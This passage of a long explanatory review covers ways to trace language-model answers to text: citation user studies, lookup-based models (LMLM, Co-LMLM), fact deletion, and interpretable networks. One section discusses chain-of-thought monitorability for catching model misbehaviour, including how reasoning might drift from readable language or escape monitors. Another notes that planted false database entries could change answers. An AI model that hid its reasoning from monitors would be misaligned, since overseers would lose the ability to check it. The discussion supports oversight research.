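One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict was that, according to the documents, a windmill on a good site could repay that energy within three years. According to the explanation of the certainty, the model was less sure that the claim was false partly because "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. That match may have influenced the model, but it gives readers no information about windmills.

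Some participants found the explanations of certainty confusing, while others used them to decide when to trust the system less. The group that saw the explanations accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

### Citations that nobody opens

People opened linked sources much less often in other studies. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which people opened at least one source behind a chatbot's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. In an earlier study with health questions, the figure was about 7%.

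The design of the fact-checking study probably explains part of the difference. The documents were on the same page, and the participants' task was to check claims. In a pilot without a time limit, people who had to decide whether each claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict. Someone who casually asks a chatbot about a mayor has less reason to check the answer, and has to leave the conversation to do so.

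Citations may affect people who never open them. In the experiment by Kim and others, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Most of them did not click the links, so Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of the sources may have mattered more than their contents. The researchers had chosen links to accurate, high-quality pages for the experiment. A respectable-looking link that seems to support a wrong answer could make people more likely to accept it.

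The fact-checking study left out the names of the sources to avoid this influence. Participants complained about the omission and tried to guess how reliable the documents were from their format, their language and, above all, their use of statistics. Some found documents with numbers more credible, although they did not know where the numbers came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to judge evidence more as people do, but it would be a mistake to train them to trust numbers in this way.

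Participants who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and the evidence less often (−0.29). Trust may not be the cause, because participants rated it after the task. Those who read the documents may have trusted the system less because they had found its mistakes.

People may also like evidence without making better use of it. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) showed three people a yes-or-no answer and a paragraph, with and without a sentence highlighted. All three preferred the highlighting, but they had previously worked on the researchers' data, and the study did not measure whether highlighting helped them notice wrong answers.

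### Predicting the model from its important passages

If a list of important passages explains how a model works, it should help an observer recognise or predict the model's output. *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026) tested this with MExGen, the scoring tools of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The observer, a language model with eight billion parameters, first saw a few examples of the output of a small model called DistilBART. It then saw a news article with five summaries and had to pick the one DistilBART wrote.

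The observer was right 6.4% of the time without the scores, and at most 8.6% of the time when the examples also showed which sentences or phrases had most influenced the summaries. Random choice would have been right 20% of the time. In most cases the observer picked a more fluent summary by Llama 3, whichever explanation it was shown.

This is weak evidence about people, who might not share the observer's preference for fluent writing. But Urban also identifies a problem that would affect people. News articles put the main facts in their opening sentences, and every good summary draws on those sentences, so knowing that DistilBART relied on the first two doesn't help distinguish its summary from the others. Similarly, C scores highest in the mayor example whether the model reads the year, remembers it or takes the first name on the list.

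### Choosing among several sets

The mayor example has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, and longer contexts can have many more. If five documents give the year and four list the mayors, there are 20 minimal sufficient sets, each pairing a document that gives the year with one that lists the mayors. A reader who went through all 20 would find the same two facts in each.

A simpler list groups the documents by the fact they supply. Any of these five gives the year, and any of these four gives the mayor. If the model needs both facts and has no other source for them, these groups are also the two minimal sets whose removal changes the answer, because the answer changes only when a whole group is missing. An editor could use the same list to find every document that needs correcting.

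The groups are less tidy if one passage can replace several others. Suppose a passage F describes how Mayor Lund opened the bridge. The minimal sufficient sets are now {F}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal answer-changing sets are {C, F} and {A, B, F}. A reader would probably prefer F, which answers the question by itself, but an editor would still need to see all four passages.

When any of several sets of passages would be enough, a product could show the reader the shortest one, or the one from the most reliable sources. It would be worth adding a second source for the year if it is independent and not a copy of the first. No choice will suit everyone. When Rosenthal and colleagues asked people to mark the sentences that answered a question, their agreement was only about 50% to 55% on one measure.

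Highlighting a sentence in its original place, instead of showing it alone, also helps readers. In the same study, people marked 427 sentences as weak evidence because they couldn't tell what the sentences referred to without the title or earlier text.

Readers also need to see evidence against the answer. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of whether a chess player has to say "check". A single paragraph supports both answers, because players customarily say it in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. Someone who saw only the first half would confidently accept "yes". Similarly, Perez and colleagues found that one sentence made people more likely to choose a wrong option, but sentences for every option helped them find the right one.

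### Showing support and influence separately

If a product put all the passages in one list of "sources", readers would not know whether a passage was listed because it supported the answer or because it affected the model. Two separate lists would avoid this, and differences between them would be informative. The table gives some possible results for the mayor question. The last row assumes the model wrongly answered "Berg".

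| Passages that support the answer | Passages whose removal changed it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C with A or B | C; A and B together | The model needed the same facts as the reader |
| C with A or B | C only | The model remembered the year or used a shortcut |
| C with A or B | None | The model could answer without these passages, whether or not it used them |
| None | C | The model may have misread C |

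In the second and third rows, the answer is correct and the reader can verify it. The second list adds a warning that the model may not follow a correction to the documents or may get the next question wrong. In the last row, only the second list gives the editor a passage to look at.

None of these user studies compared one combined list with two separate ones, so we don't know whether readers would understand the difference. A reader might take "removing this passage changed the answer" to mean that the passage proves it. A second list also takes time to read, and participants in the fact-checking study already opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. Most readers should probably see the supporting and contradicting passages first, with the deletion results available on request. People who maintain the system would need both from the start.

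## How can a model be built to look facts up in text instead of remembering them?

A model that remembers who was mayor can still answer "Lund" after someone deletes C. To make the answer depend on the documents, developers have to change how the model is trained so that it never stores the fact.

Ordinary RAG supplies documents to a model after training. Two earlier designs also used documents during training. REALM (2020) trained a search program together with a language model and put the documents the search program found into the model's input. RETRO (2022) fed retrieved pieces of text into the model's attention calculations. Retrieved text reduces the need to memorize the facts it contains, but neither design prevents the model from memorizing them.

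| Design | When the model gets outside text | What discourages it from memorizing facts |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with a finished model | When it answers | Nothing |
| REALM and RETRO | In training and when it answers | Retrieved text often makes memorizing unnecessary |
| Limited Memory Language Models | In training and when it answers | Training also gives no reward for predicting the values it looks up |

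### From a sentence to a lookup

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduced the last of these designs, the limited memory language model (LMLM). An LMLM pauses in the middle of a sentence, writes a query, receives a value from a database and continues. Each database entry has the form (entity, relation) → value.

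They prepared the training text in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read a small sample of passages and inserted a lookup before each fact.
2. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned from this sample, and the researchers discarded the 10% of lookups that it found hardest to predict. Some of these depended on later text, which GPT-4o had seen but a model writing from left to right would not have.
3. Another copy of the smaller model learned from the cleaned sample and added lookups to a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens.
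4. The researchers gathered the facts in these lookups into a database of 54.6 million entries.

The table follows one sentence through the process. The angle brackets stand for special markers that open and close a lookup.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769. |
| Database entry | (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769 |
| Training example | Napoleon was born on ⟨Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769⟩ August 15, 1769. |
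| What the finished model writes first | Napoleon was born on ⟨Napoleon, Birth Date → |
| What the software inserts | August 15, 1769⟩ |
| What the model writes next | August 15, 1769. |

The software looks for the entry whose meaning is closest to the query, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". If no entry is close enough, it returns "unknown".

### The masked loss

Language models normally learn by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly they do, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of this calculation. For a training example with tokens x₁ to x_T and a model with weights θ, the loss is:

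L(θ) = −[m₁ log p(x₁) + m₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + m_T log p(x_T | all earlier tokens)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The number m is 0 for tokens in a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Napoleon's birth date is a single token and that an untrained model gives it a probability of 1%. In the original sentence, the date adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, and the model can reduce this by memorizing the date. In the training example, the date appears twice. The first copy, inside the lookup, adds nothing to the loss, whatever its probability. The second copy does count, but the model can repeat the date from the lookup. If it does so with a probability of 99%, the second copy adds only about 0.01, so memorizing the date would barely reduce the loss.

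The query also counts towards the loss, so the model has to learn to look up a birth date after "Napoleon was born on", but it doesn't have to learn the date itself.

### How accurate are the models?

Zhao and colleagues trained four sizes of LMLM, from 124 million to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a standard model of the same design trained on the same text without lookups. They first measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

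When the LMLMs wrote their own queries, their perplexity was on average 1.98 lower than that of the standard models. The largest LMLM had a perplexity of 6.3, compared with 7.7 for its standard counterpart. The LMLMs had some help in this test, because the annotating model had marked where each lookup should go and they saw the returned value before predicting it. The result shows that they could write useful queries and use the replies, but it doesn't show that they were better at language in general.

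On five tests of common sense and language understanding, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8 and its standard counterpart 37.7. Random guessing would score 30.7, only about 7 points lower, so these tests could not have shown a large loss of ability.

The differences were larger on three tests of factual accuracy. FactScore measures what share of the claims in generated biographies a trusted source supports. In T-REx, models complete factual statements, and in this version of PopQA, they answer questions about obscure subjects.

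| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

The LMLM came close to a model 18 times its size on the first two tests and beat it easily on the third. But the LMLM could look facts up in its database, while the Llama models had to answer from their weights. The researchers also forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx and made lookups more likely in the biographies, so these scores don't measure how well the model picks when to look up a fact without such help.

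A small model with RAG is a fairer comparison. GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, given four short Wikipedia passages for each question, scored 20.1% on FactScore, 75.8% on T-REx and 37.5% on PopQA. An LMLM of the same size scored 23.9%, 58.7% and 52.0% on the same tests. RAG probably did so well on T-REx because the test's statements come from Wikipedia, where a search can find the original sentence. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, and a model better at using documents might have scored higher on FactScore and PopQA.

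Using external knowledge also takes more compute in both training and answering. An 8-billion-parameter model has to annotate the whole training collection once, and the LMLM then has to generate extra tokens to write a query for every fact it looks up.

### What stays in the weights?

When Zhao and colleagues disconnected the database, the largest LMLM's score fell from 31.9% to 12.8% on FactScore and from 58.1% to 38.5% on T-REx. That last score was well below the standard model's 52.0%, which suggests that the LMLM had memorized less. It could have guessed some of the T-REx statements it still completed correctly, since a statement about an Indian film-maker, for example, has only a few likely endings. It could also have memorized facts that the annotating model missed, because it was trained on those in the ordinary way.

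Like other closed-book results, these scores may underestimate what the model remembers, in this case because it has learned to answer by using lookups.

The training loss is more direct evidence. In an experiment with facts about fictional authors, a model trained in the ordinary way quickly became better at predicting the facts, while a model trained with the masked loss did not, even though its training examples contained the same facts.

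### Deleting and editing facts

The fictional authors come from TOFU, a test of whether a model can forget chosen facts. It has 4,000 questions about 200 authors, and the model has to forget the answers to 200 of those questions. Ideally, it then behaves like a model that never saw those answers. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success because the test found no clear difference between them.

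Zhao and colleagues taught an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to use lookups, then deleted the relevant database entries. The resulting LMLM passed the test with a p-value of 0.31. NPO, a method that retrains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, also passed, with 0.14, but it reduced the model's score for general usefulness from 0.60 to 0.45. The LMLM scored 0.55. That score isn't fully comparable, because the researchers calculated some of the probabilities behind it differently for the two kinds of model, but they report that the deletion itself didn't reduce the LMLM's usefulness.

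Some trace of the facts may remain even if the p-value is above 0.05. The test also suits a database unusually well, because the facts were invented and the researchers assumed that the database covered them all. Deleting a real fact is harder, because the model may have learned it from a sentence that nobody annotated, or because another entry may repeat it, as B repeats A in the mayor example.

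MQuAKE-Remastered tests editing with questions that depend on several facts, as the mayor question does, after facts have been changed. The 382-million-parameter LMLM answered 69.6% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the best earlier method in the comparison answered 61.8%.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The LMLM was trained on 5,334 similar questions and used the benchmark's own database, which contained the correct facts. The earlier methods ran on a different model, Vicuna-7B, and their scores came from another paper. The experiment shows that a small model can follow a chain of edited entries when the entries are right, but doesn't establish that LMLMs are better at this than other systems.

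### Queries without words

An LMLM's queries have to fit the form (entity, relation). *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by replacing the written query with a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity.

To look up a fact, Co-LMLM produces one special marker. The software reads the vector at that point, finds the database entry with the closest vector and inserts the entry's text. That text is a phrase copied from a source document, and the entry records which document it came from.

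To train the model to produce useful vectors, the researchers paired each fact with a generated question, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Let f be the vector at the point in the document where the model needs the fact, q the vector for the matching question, and q₁ to q_B the vectors for all the questions in the same batch of training examples. The matching loss is:

−log [exp(f · q / τ) / (exp(f · q₁ / τ) + … + exp(f · q_B / τ))]

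The product f · q is higher when the two vectors are more alike, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences. The loss is low when f is much closer to its own question than to the others. The researchers averaged this with a version that matches each question to the right place in the document. They then added a quarter of the result to a masked loss like the one in LMLM.

They compared Co-LMLM with a standard model and with their own rebuilt version of LMLM. The table gives the results for models with about 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified are two more collections of factual questions.

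| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Rebuilt LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM without its database | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM did much better than the rebuilt LMLM on every test except T-REx, where they tied. Its perplexity on simple encyclopedia articles was 10.5, compared with 14.0 for the standard model. It also passed the TOFU test after the researchers deleted entries from its database.

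The size of the gain over LMLM is less certain. Feldman and colleagues describe their rebuilt LMLM as stronger than the original, but it scored 26.6 on PopQA, while the original paper reported 50.8 for a model of similar size. The original researchers had rewritten each question as a sentence to complete, which may explain much of the difference. Testing both models on both versions of the questions would help settle this.

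A larger training run added 90 billion tokens of web text and raised Co-LMLM's SimpleQA Verified score to 21.7. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is about level with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA Verified is designed to measure what models know from their weights, and Co-LMLM could look facts up in text. Its score shows that the lookups work, but doesn't show that it is as capable as those models.

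Co-LMLM doesn't always look facts up when it should. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. On PopQA, most of the larger model's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused the right entry once it had found it.

These errors are harder to diagnose in Co-LMLM than in LMLM. Suppose the model looks up the bridge's opening year and gets the year of the town hall fire. In LMLM, a reader can check the written query to see whether it named the wrong building or the search returned the wrong entry. In Co-LMLM, the reader sees only the returned phrase and its source. In tests, a version that writes its queries as ordinary questions was less accurate than Co-LMLM and generated more tokens.

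However, a model that writes a query doesn't necessarily use the reply. An earlier version of the LMLM paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), includes a generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura. The model queried the database for the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", but the model wrote "2013". The year presumably came from its weights, as a memory or a guess.

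### Old and contradictory entries

A model that depends on a database will repeat the database's mistakes. If one entry dates a bridge's opening to 1932 and another to 1937, an LMLM receives whichever entry best matches its query, with no sign that the two disagree. In ordinary RAG, adding a corrected document leaves the old ones in place, so the model may receive them along with the correction and follow the majority.

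ERASE (2025) deals with this when a new document arrives, before anyone asks a question. A language model compares the document with related entries in the store, then rewrites or deletes those that are no longer true. When the archivist's report gives the year as 1937, ERASE should add the report and correct the entries that came from A and B. It should also correct any entry that names Lund as the mayor who opened the bridge, which a search for "1932" would miss.

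The method relies on the new document being right. If the archivist made a mistake, ERASE could replace two correct entries with a wrong one, and answers to later questions would show no trace of the disagreement. Keeping the original documents and a record of each change would let an editor reverse the error.

### Which facts fit in a database?

Zhao and colleagues tested how many facts to move out of the weights by keeping only some of the lookups in the training text, starting with the facts that were hardest for a standard model to learn. Moving more facts into the database lowered perplexity and improved the biographies, and moving all of them worked best. But this applies only to facts that fit the form (entity, relation) → value.

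Even simple facts can be awkward to store as database entries. Suppose the database stores C as three entries, such as (Lund, Term as Mayor) → 1930 to 1936. A model asked who was mayor in 1932 can't look up this entry without already having the name Lund, which is the answer. It needs an entry that starts from the town or the year. An explanation of why the bridge opened late, or an account of a dispute between historians, would be even harder to divide into such entries.

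Co-LMLM can store any short phrase, which helps with awkward relations but not with an argument that spans several paragraphs. RAG handles such arguments more easily because it supplies whole passages. Both papers suggest combining the two approaches.

The annotating model selects which facts go into the database. If it misses a fact, the LMLM may memorize that fact, and if it misreads one, the database will contain an error. Feldman and colleagues reduced the second risk by storing exact phrases from the source. This keeps the model from inventing a phrase, but it can still mark the wrong one or pair it with a misleading question.

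### Would it work for larger models?

Commercial models in 2026 are far more capable than any model in these experiments. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 382 million parameters. Co-LMLM's largest training run used about 90 billion tokens of web text, while SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary model of the same size, was trained on 4 trillion.

Larger models also do things that these experiments barely tested, such as writing software and reasoning through long problems. This work takes a lot of background knowledge, and a model needs some of it just to realize that it should look something up. For example, a model that had never learned roughly when steel bridges became common might not question a document that dated one to 1732. Experiments on models this small can't show how much knowledge a larger model could move to a database before its reasoning got worse.

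Co-LMLM would also need a way to keep its database usable after further training. The model produced the vectors stored with the database's entries, and fine-tuning may change the vectors it produces for new queries so that they no longer match the stored ones. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem open. It matters because companies usually fine-tune their models heavily before release.

Converting an existing model is easier than training a new one, but it achieves less. The TOFU experiment showed that an existing model can learn to keep new facts in a database, but the conversion did not remove the facts it had already memorized. A company that wanted those facts out of the weights would have to train a new model from scratch.

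## Does reliance on readable text make a model easier to understand?

If a model remembers "Lund", it gives that answer whatever passages an investigator deletes. Making the model depend on text is supposed to remove this second source. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. People can read text, correct it, delete it and trace it to an author.
2. The model cannot produce the fact from its weights.
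3. An investigator can find and delete all the text that states or implies the fact.

If these hold and the model no longer answers "Lund" after the deletion, the text must have supplied the fact, because nothing else could have. This matches the version of Lewis's story with only one assassin. If the model still answers "Lund", it can reach that answer without the fact, by guessing or by a shortcut such as taking the first name in C.

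A model's memory of a fact can greatly increase the number of runs a test needs. The test has to detect the difference between how often the model answers "Lund" with all the passages and how often it does so after the deletion. If the model answers "Lund" from memory alone in 95% of runs and the passages raise this to 99%, an investigator needs well over 200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model has no memory of the fact and guesses right in 5% of runs, and the passages again raise this to 99%, five runs of each version are enough.

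Each design leaves its developers with something to secure.

| Design | What people can read | What developers still have to secure |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with a finished model | The retrieved passages | That the weights lack the fact |
| LMLM | The queries and the returned values | That the annotating model marked every statement of the fact before training |
| Co-LMLM | The returned phrases and their source documents | The same, plus a way to tell what the model was looking for |
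| Written reasoning | The reasoning, if the company shows it | That the model cannot do the same steps without writing them down |

The share of facts missing from the weights varies from test to test. Feldman and colleagues found that without its database, Co-LMLM lost nearly all its right answers on SimpleQA Verified but kept about a third of them on PopQA, some perhaps by guessing. An investigator therefore can't assume that a lookup model's weights lack the date the bridge opened, and should test the model with the database switched off.

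### Drexler's knowledge stores

In 2022, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued more broadly for storing knowledge outside the network. Large language models had memorized telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi, and he thought it implausible that training an enormous network was the best way to store such details. He expected future systems to keep detailed knowledge in a separate store and use their networks for common sense and skills they need constantly.

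Drexler thought this could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. People could examine and correct what a system knows. Systems could also draw on law, history and fiction to learn what people care about. Many systems could share one store, so a single correction would reach all of them, whatever each had learned from its own experience and rewards.

His stores, though, would hold networks of linked vectors rather than plain text, with the vectors serving as words and the links as grammar. He called these quasilinguistic neural representations. An entry about Lund might connect a vector for the man to a vector for the town through a link representing holding office. The vectors could also carry shades of meaning that are hard to put into a sentence.

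Drexler did not expect people to be able to read all of this. Where the contents stay close to ordinary language, software could translate them into sentences, with some loss. Other contents might need diagrams or demonstrations, and would be clear only in outline. In the worst case he considered plausible, people could recognise that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but most of its content would be obscure.

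This is a weaker guarantee than plain text provides. If an entry translates as "Lund was mayor from 1930 to 1936", a reader can check that sentence but can't tell whether the answer depended on something the translation left out.

Drexler also noted that a system could rely on a store without always consulting it, if it copied the often-used contents into a network. That would be faster, but it would bring back the problem of memory. If an editor changed the bridge's date in the store, the network could keep using 1932 until someone retrained it.

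### Does the hard part stay in the weights?

Moving facts into text still leaves a great deal in the model's weights, as Zhao and colleagues intended. In their example, the weights should hold the general knowledge that Napoleon had a mother and was born at some place and time, while the date, the place and the names go into the database. For the mayor question, the model would still depend on its weights to know that it should compare a year with terms of office. The weights would also determine whether it relies on a document and whether it looks anything up.

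A critic of Drexler's proposal took this objection further. The critic argued that if a system with a readable store can do everything an unrestricted system can, it must still be doing the calculations that people couldn't follow. Training will push those calculations into the unrestricted parts of the system, and will do so more effectively as training methods improve.

Drexler replied that the critic was imagining one all-purpose agent. He expected many specialised systems, each with enough capacity for its task but not vastly more, which would limit where knowledge could be stored. He may be right about those systems, but his argument offers little reassurance about the large general-purpose models that companies sell today.

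A more modest reply is that readable text can help distinguish factual errors from reasoning errors, even if it explains only one of the two. Suppose the log shows that the model looked up the right year and the right list of mayors but still answered "Holm". The model had the right facts, so it must have used them incorrectly. When a model answers from memory, an investigator often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a false belief or bad reasoning.

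### Can people see how the model used the text?

Feldman and colleagues write that external knowledge would help with monitoring and auditing "if the pathways for using knowledge remain legible". Their design, Co-LMLM, meets this condition only in part, because nobody can read its queries.

An investigator can get around some of this by changing the stored year to 1937 and checking whether the answer becomes "Berg". This test is fairer with a lookup model than with an ordinary one, because a model that never learned the year has no memory that could conflict with the edit. But two models can respond identically to every edit and still calculate their answers differently, so the test can't fully show how the model used the text.

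Duplicates remain a problem. If 50 articles mention the year the bridge opened, Co-LMLM's database can hold 50 entries with that year, and deleting one leaves 49 that the model can use instead. Software can search for the others, but it may miss an entry that gives the year indirectly.

When two entries contain the same fact, the log of lookups is more useful than deleting entries. Co-LMLM receives only one entry per lookup, so the log can show whether it received the year from the newspaper history or the engineering survey, which a deletion test can't. In ordinary RAG, both passages would be in the context together. The log still shows only what the model received, and the model may not have used it.

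### A store too large to read

Nobody will read all of Feldman and colleagues' databases, even if anyone can open them. The Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, and the one that adds web text has about 2.2 billion. At one entry per second, without breaks, reading the smaller one would take more than seven years and the larger one about 70.

Supporters can reply that nobody needs to read the whole database, because a person can check one answer by reading the few entries the model looked up, and check a subject by searching for it. This works well for mistakes that someone has a reason to look for, but less well for others. If an auditor reads 300 random entries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit), which would mean 22 million false entries in the larger database.

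A large database also makes it easier to hide a deliberate falsehood. Co-LMLM takes only the entry whose vector best matches the query, so a single false entry could change an answer. People can plant falsehoods in ordinary training data too, and those are much harder to remove from the weights. An editor who finds a false database entry can delete it, look up its source and check what else came from there. But the source is only useful if someone has verified it, since an attacker can put any name on a document.

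A smaller database would be easier for people to read, but the model would perform worse. With only the Wikipedia database, Co-LMLM predicted ordinary web text poorly, and adding the web entries improved its predictions substantially. The researchers had to compress the larger database's vectors further to fit it in memory.

Even with this database, a lookup model doesn't always beat a larger ordinary one. SmolLM2-1.7B, which has almost five times as many parameters as Co-LMLM and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, scored 45.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 for Co-LMLM. But on SimpleQA Verified, Co-LMLM scored 21.7 and SmolLM2-1.7B scored 2.1. Lookups seem to help most with obscure facts, which a model is least likely to have memorized. For famous facts, developers who care only about accuracy may get better results from a larger model.

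### Text the model writes for itself

Models also depend on text that they produce, such as the reasoning many of them write before an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, discusses this dependence. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for written reasoning, and it is monitorable to the extent that a person or program reading it can detect what the model is doing. The paper is mainly about catching misbehaviour, but its argument resembles the one for external facts.

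The argument depends on the structure of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. The model calculates each token in a series of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If a result from a late layer needs further work in an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where the model writes out steps that it could have done without writing them.

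If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, it can't have reached the answer through unwritten reasoning alone, just as a model that hasn't memorized a fact can't have recalled it. This applies only to hard problems. Matching a year to a list of mayors takes two short steps, and a capable model may not need to write down either. If it does write "The bridge opened in 1932, when Lund was mayor", it might have used that sentence to reach the answer or worked out the answer without it.

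Even on hard problems, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant part might not appear there, and that a model could in principle use words with private meanings. They think people can usually follow the text because models were first trained on human writing.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to measure legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning includes the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. The sentence about the bridge would score well on both, even though it doesn't give a source for the year.

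Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this source of information in several ways:

- Rewarding models only for correct final answers, on a much larger scale, might let their reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- Training the reasoning itself to be short or inoffensive might make it a less accurate record.
- Training the final answers to please people might have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both.
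- New designs might let models carry out long chains of reasoning without writing anything.

The paper recommends that companies measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and releasing models. For example, a company could return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to follow. The paper makes no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but public attention might also push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

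OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests designed to put monitoring under pressure. It described preserving monitorability as a core goal but added that auditors would also need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported a separate concern about Astra's design. Astra is a looped Transformer, so it can pass information through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. A late layer's result can therefore return to an early layer without being written as text. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.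 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the position paper, called for an industry-wide standard.

Notes are a simpler case. A model working on a long task may write notes, then resume later with only those notes in its context. If the notes give the year as 1932 and the model can't find or remember it any other way, changing the year in the notes to 1937 should change the model's answer. The notes can be wrong, and people can trace the year to an outside source only if the model recorded where it found it.

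### Making the network itself interpretable

A rival proposal is to leave knowledge in the weights and train the network so that people can understand parts of its calculation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. For any piece of output, the model scores the input words and a set of concepts, and lists similar training documents.

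They call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training ensures five things:

- The parts that the explanation names belong to the calculation that produces the output.
- The scores predict, within a stated error, what happens when someone changes those parts.
- The model has trained on inputs or internal states changed in the same way.
- The descriptions that people see match what the parts represent.
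- The named parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues are careful to add that this does not make the whole model understandable.

The concept scores come from a step just before the output. The network calculates a list of numbers, h, which an ordinary model would use directly to score each possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

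h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, u is a similar sum for unknown concepts, and ε is whatever remains. If W_y is the vector for token y, the token's score is:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

One can calculate each concept's share of the score with simple arithmetic. The known concepts are more than 33,000 topics and styles that the researchers extracted from millions of documents with the help of other language models. The model learned about three times as many unknown concepts by itself.

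On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the three terms. That figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could understand. In its final form, the model uses up to 160 concepts for each token, and 128 of them are unknown.

The split is also exact only for the last step, and an ordinary opaque network calculates h before that. The split might show that a concept such as local government raised the score of "Lund", but not whether the name came from C or from the weights.

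The input scores address this more directly. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden tokens, so hiding a passage is a less unnatural test for it than for most models. But Madsen and colleagues calculate the scores with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem. This method also moves gradually from a hidden token to the real one, through intermediate inputs that the model never saw in training. An investigator could hide whole passages instead, but hiding only A or only B would still not reveal whether the model had relied on it, because the model could answer from the other passage or from memory.

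### What does interpretability cost?

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and its share would fall below 1% in the largest models if the library stayed the same size. To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, using a wide range of computing budgets. They fitted the lowest loss at each budget C to the formula:

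loss = a × C^α

For models that write from left to right, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so the models with concepts improved slightly faster as the budget grew. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces performance only a little, and that the reduction does not grow with scale. They add that the library overburdens the smallest models, which exaggerates the later improvement. For Steerling-8B, a more detailed formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The comparisons with and without concepts used much smaller models, so the reduction in performance at eight billion parameters is still an extrapolation.

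On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3, after using 2 to 16 times as much computing power. So a model with these constraints can be useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much the constraints lower its scores, because the models also differed in training data and design.

Some problems came from the interpretable training itself. The researchers hid more and more of the text during training, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. A gentler schedule and better data later reversed this. Steering (strengthening a concept to change what the model writes) also worked poorly at first. It failed at every strength for about a third of the concepts, because the model had never trained with concepts altered in this way. After extra training, steering scored 1.15 out of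 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, close to the 1.16 that describing the concept in the prompt had scored before that training.

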